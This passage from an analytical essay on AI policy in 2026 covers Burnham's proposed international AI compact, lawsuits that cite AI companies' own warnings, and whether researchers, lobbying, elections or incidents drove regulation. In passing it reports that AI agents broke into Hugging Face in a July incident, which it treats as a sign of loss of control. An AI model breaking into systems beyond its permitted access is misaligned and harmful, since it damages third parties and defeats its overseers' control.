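Burnham's policy predated the letter. He had announced his G20 plan in September, with Britain as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). (Pielke might object that a country with a large AI industry has a stake in the result.) The letter and the conversations in the days before it more likely explain the urgency. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, and he told the committee that even people in the laboratories were worried and wanted governments to intervene. He suggested that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", a distinctive part of the plan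 Amodei had published in September. Byrne's committee had recently recommended similar principles, so Burnham may have got the idea from more than one source.

Incidents mattered as well. An attack on the welfare ministry had just disrupted government, and investigators suspected the attackers had used AI tools. Burnham said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, had asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also questioned Matt Clifford's new lobbying job at Anthropic. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and remained chair of a public research agency. When people move between government and AI companies, outsiders can't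 easily tell whether they bring expertise or a commercial interest.

The Compact is still a proposal. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law. Britain cannot bind the companies' home governments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China.

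### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026 four American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, asking the court to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) starts with the July break-in and other incidents, then quotes warnings from the companies and their leaders. These include Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Musk's talk of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

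The plaintiffs argue that the companies know the danger, admit that they can't reliably control their models, and carry on. Statements like these help the plaintiffs because a company can hardly dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist. But some of the quotations are weaker evidence than others. Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction, and Swenson (2026) notes in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that he also gave a 75 percent chance that they would go well. Anthropic told investors that an AI catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. This is better evidence because the company could face legal consequences for misleading investors. However, lawyers tend to list every conceivable danger in such documents, and knowing about a risk does not in itself break California's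 unfair competition law.

Another lawsuit is over the opposite behaviour. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. A cautious company lawyer could conclude from the two cases that executives should say less about danger and about cooperation. If executives do say less, the public will find it harder to learn what the companies believe, however the judges rule.

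### Which causes mattered most?

The clearest comparison is between the federal government and California. In 2025 officials in both could hear the same researchers, yet the federal government dismantled rules on AI safety while California passed a law. Researchers' statements therefore can't explain the difference, and who held office explains a good deal of it. The Democrats, who have stressed the need to regulate AI, won back Congress in November 2026, so the next two years will test this further. If federal rules follow, the election will again be an obvious alternative to researchers' statements as an explanation.

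Lobbying best explains why SB 53 requires so little, although it failed to save the ban on state laws. Public opinion gives politicians room to act but does not determine the details. Most Americans in Pew's survey feared too little regulation, but that finding would not help anyone choose between requiring an audit and requiring a published report. Researchers seem to have had most effect on such details, by supplying thresholds, definitions and testing methods once politicians had decided to act.

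Incidents have probably done more than researchers' statements to create urgency in 2026. Still, people might have mistaken a break-in by software agents for ordinary computer crime if nobody had spent years explaining what loss of control would look like. This is hard to test because no country had the incidents without the warnings.

The Trump administration cites competition with China as a reason not to restrict American companies, while Amodei and Burnham cite it as a reason for an international agreement. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, but the declaration has no provisions for admitting inspectors or delaying models.
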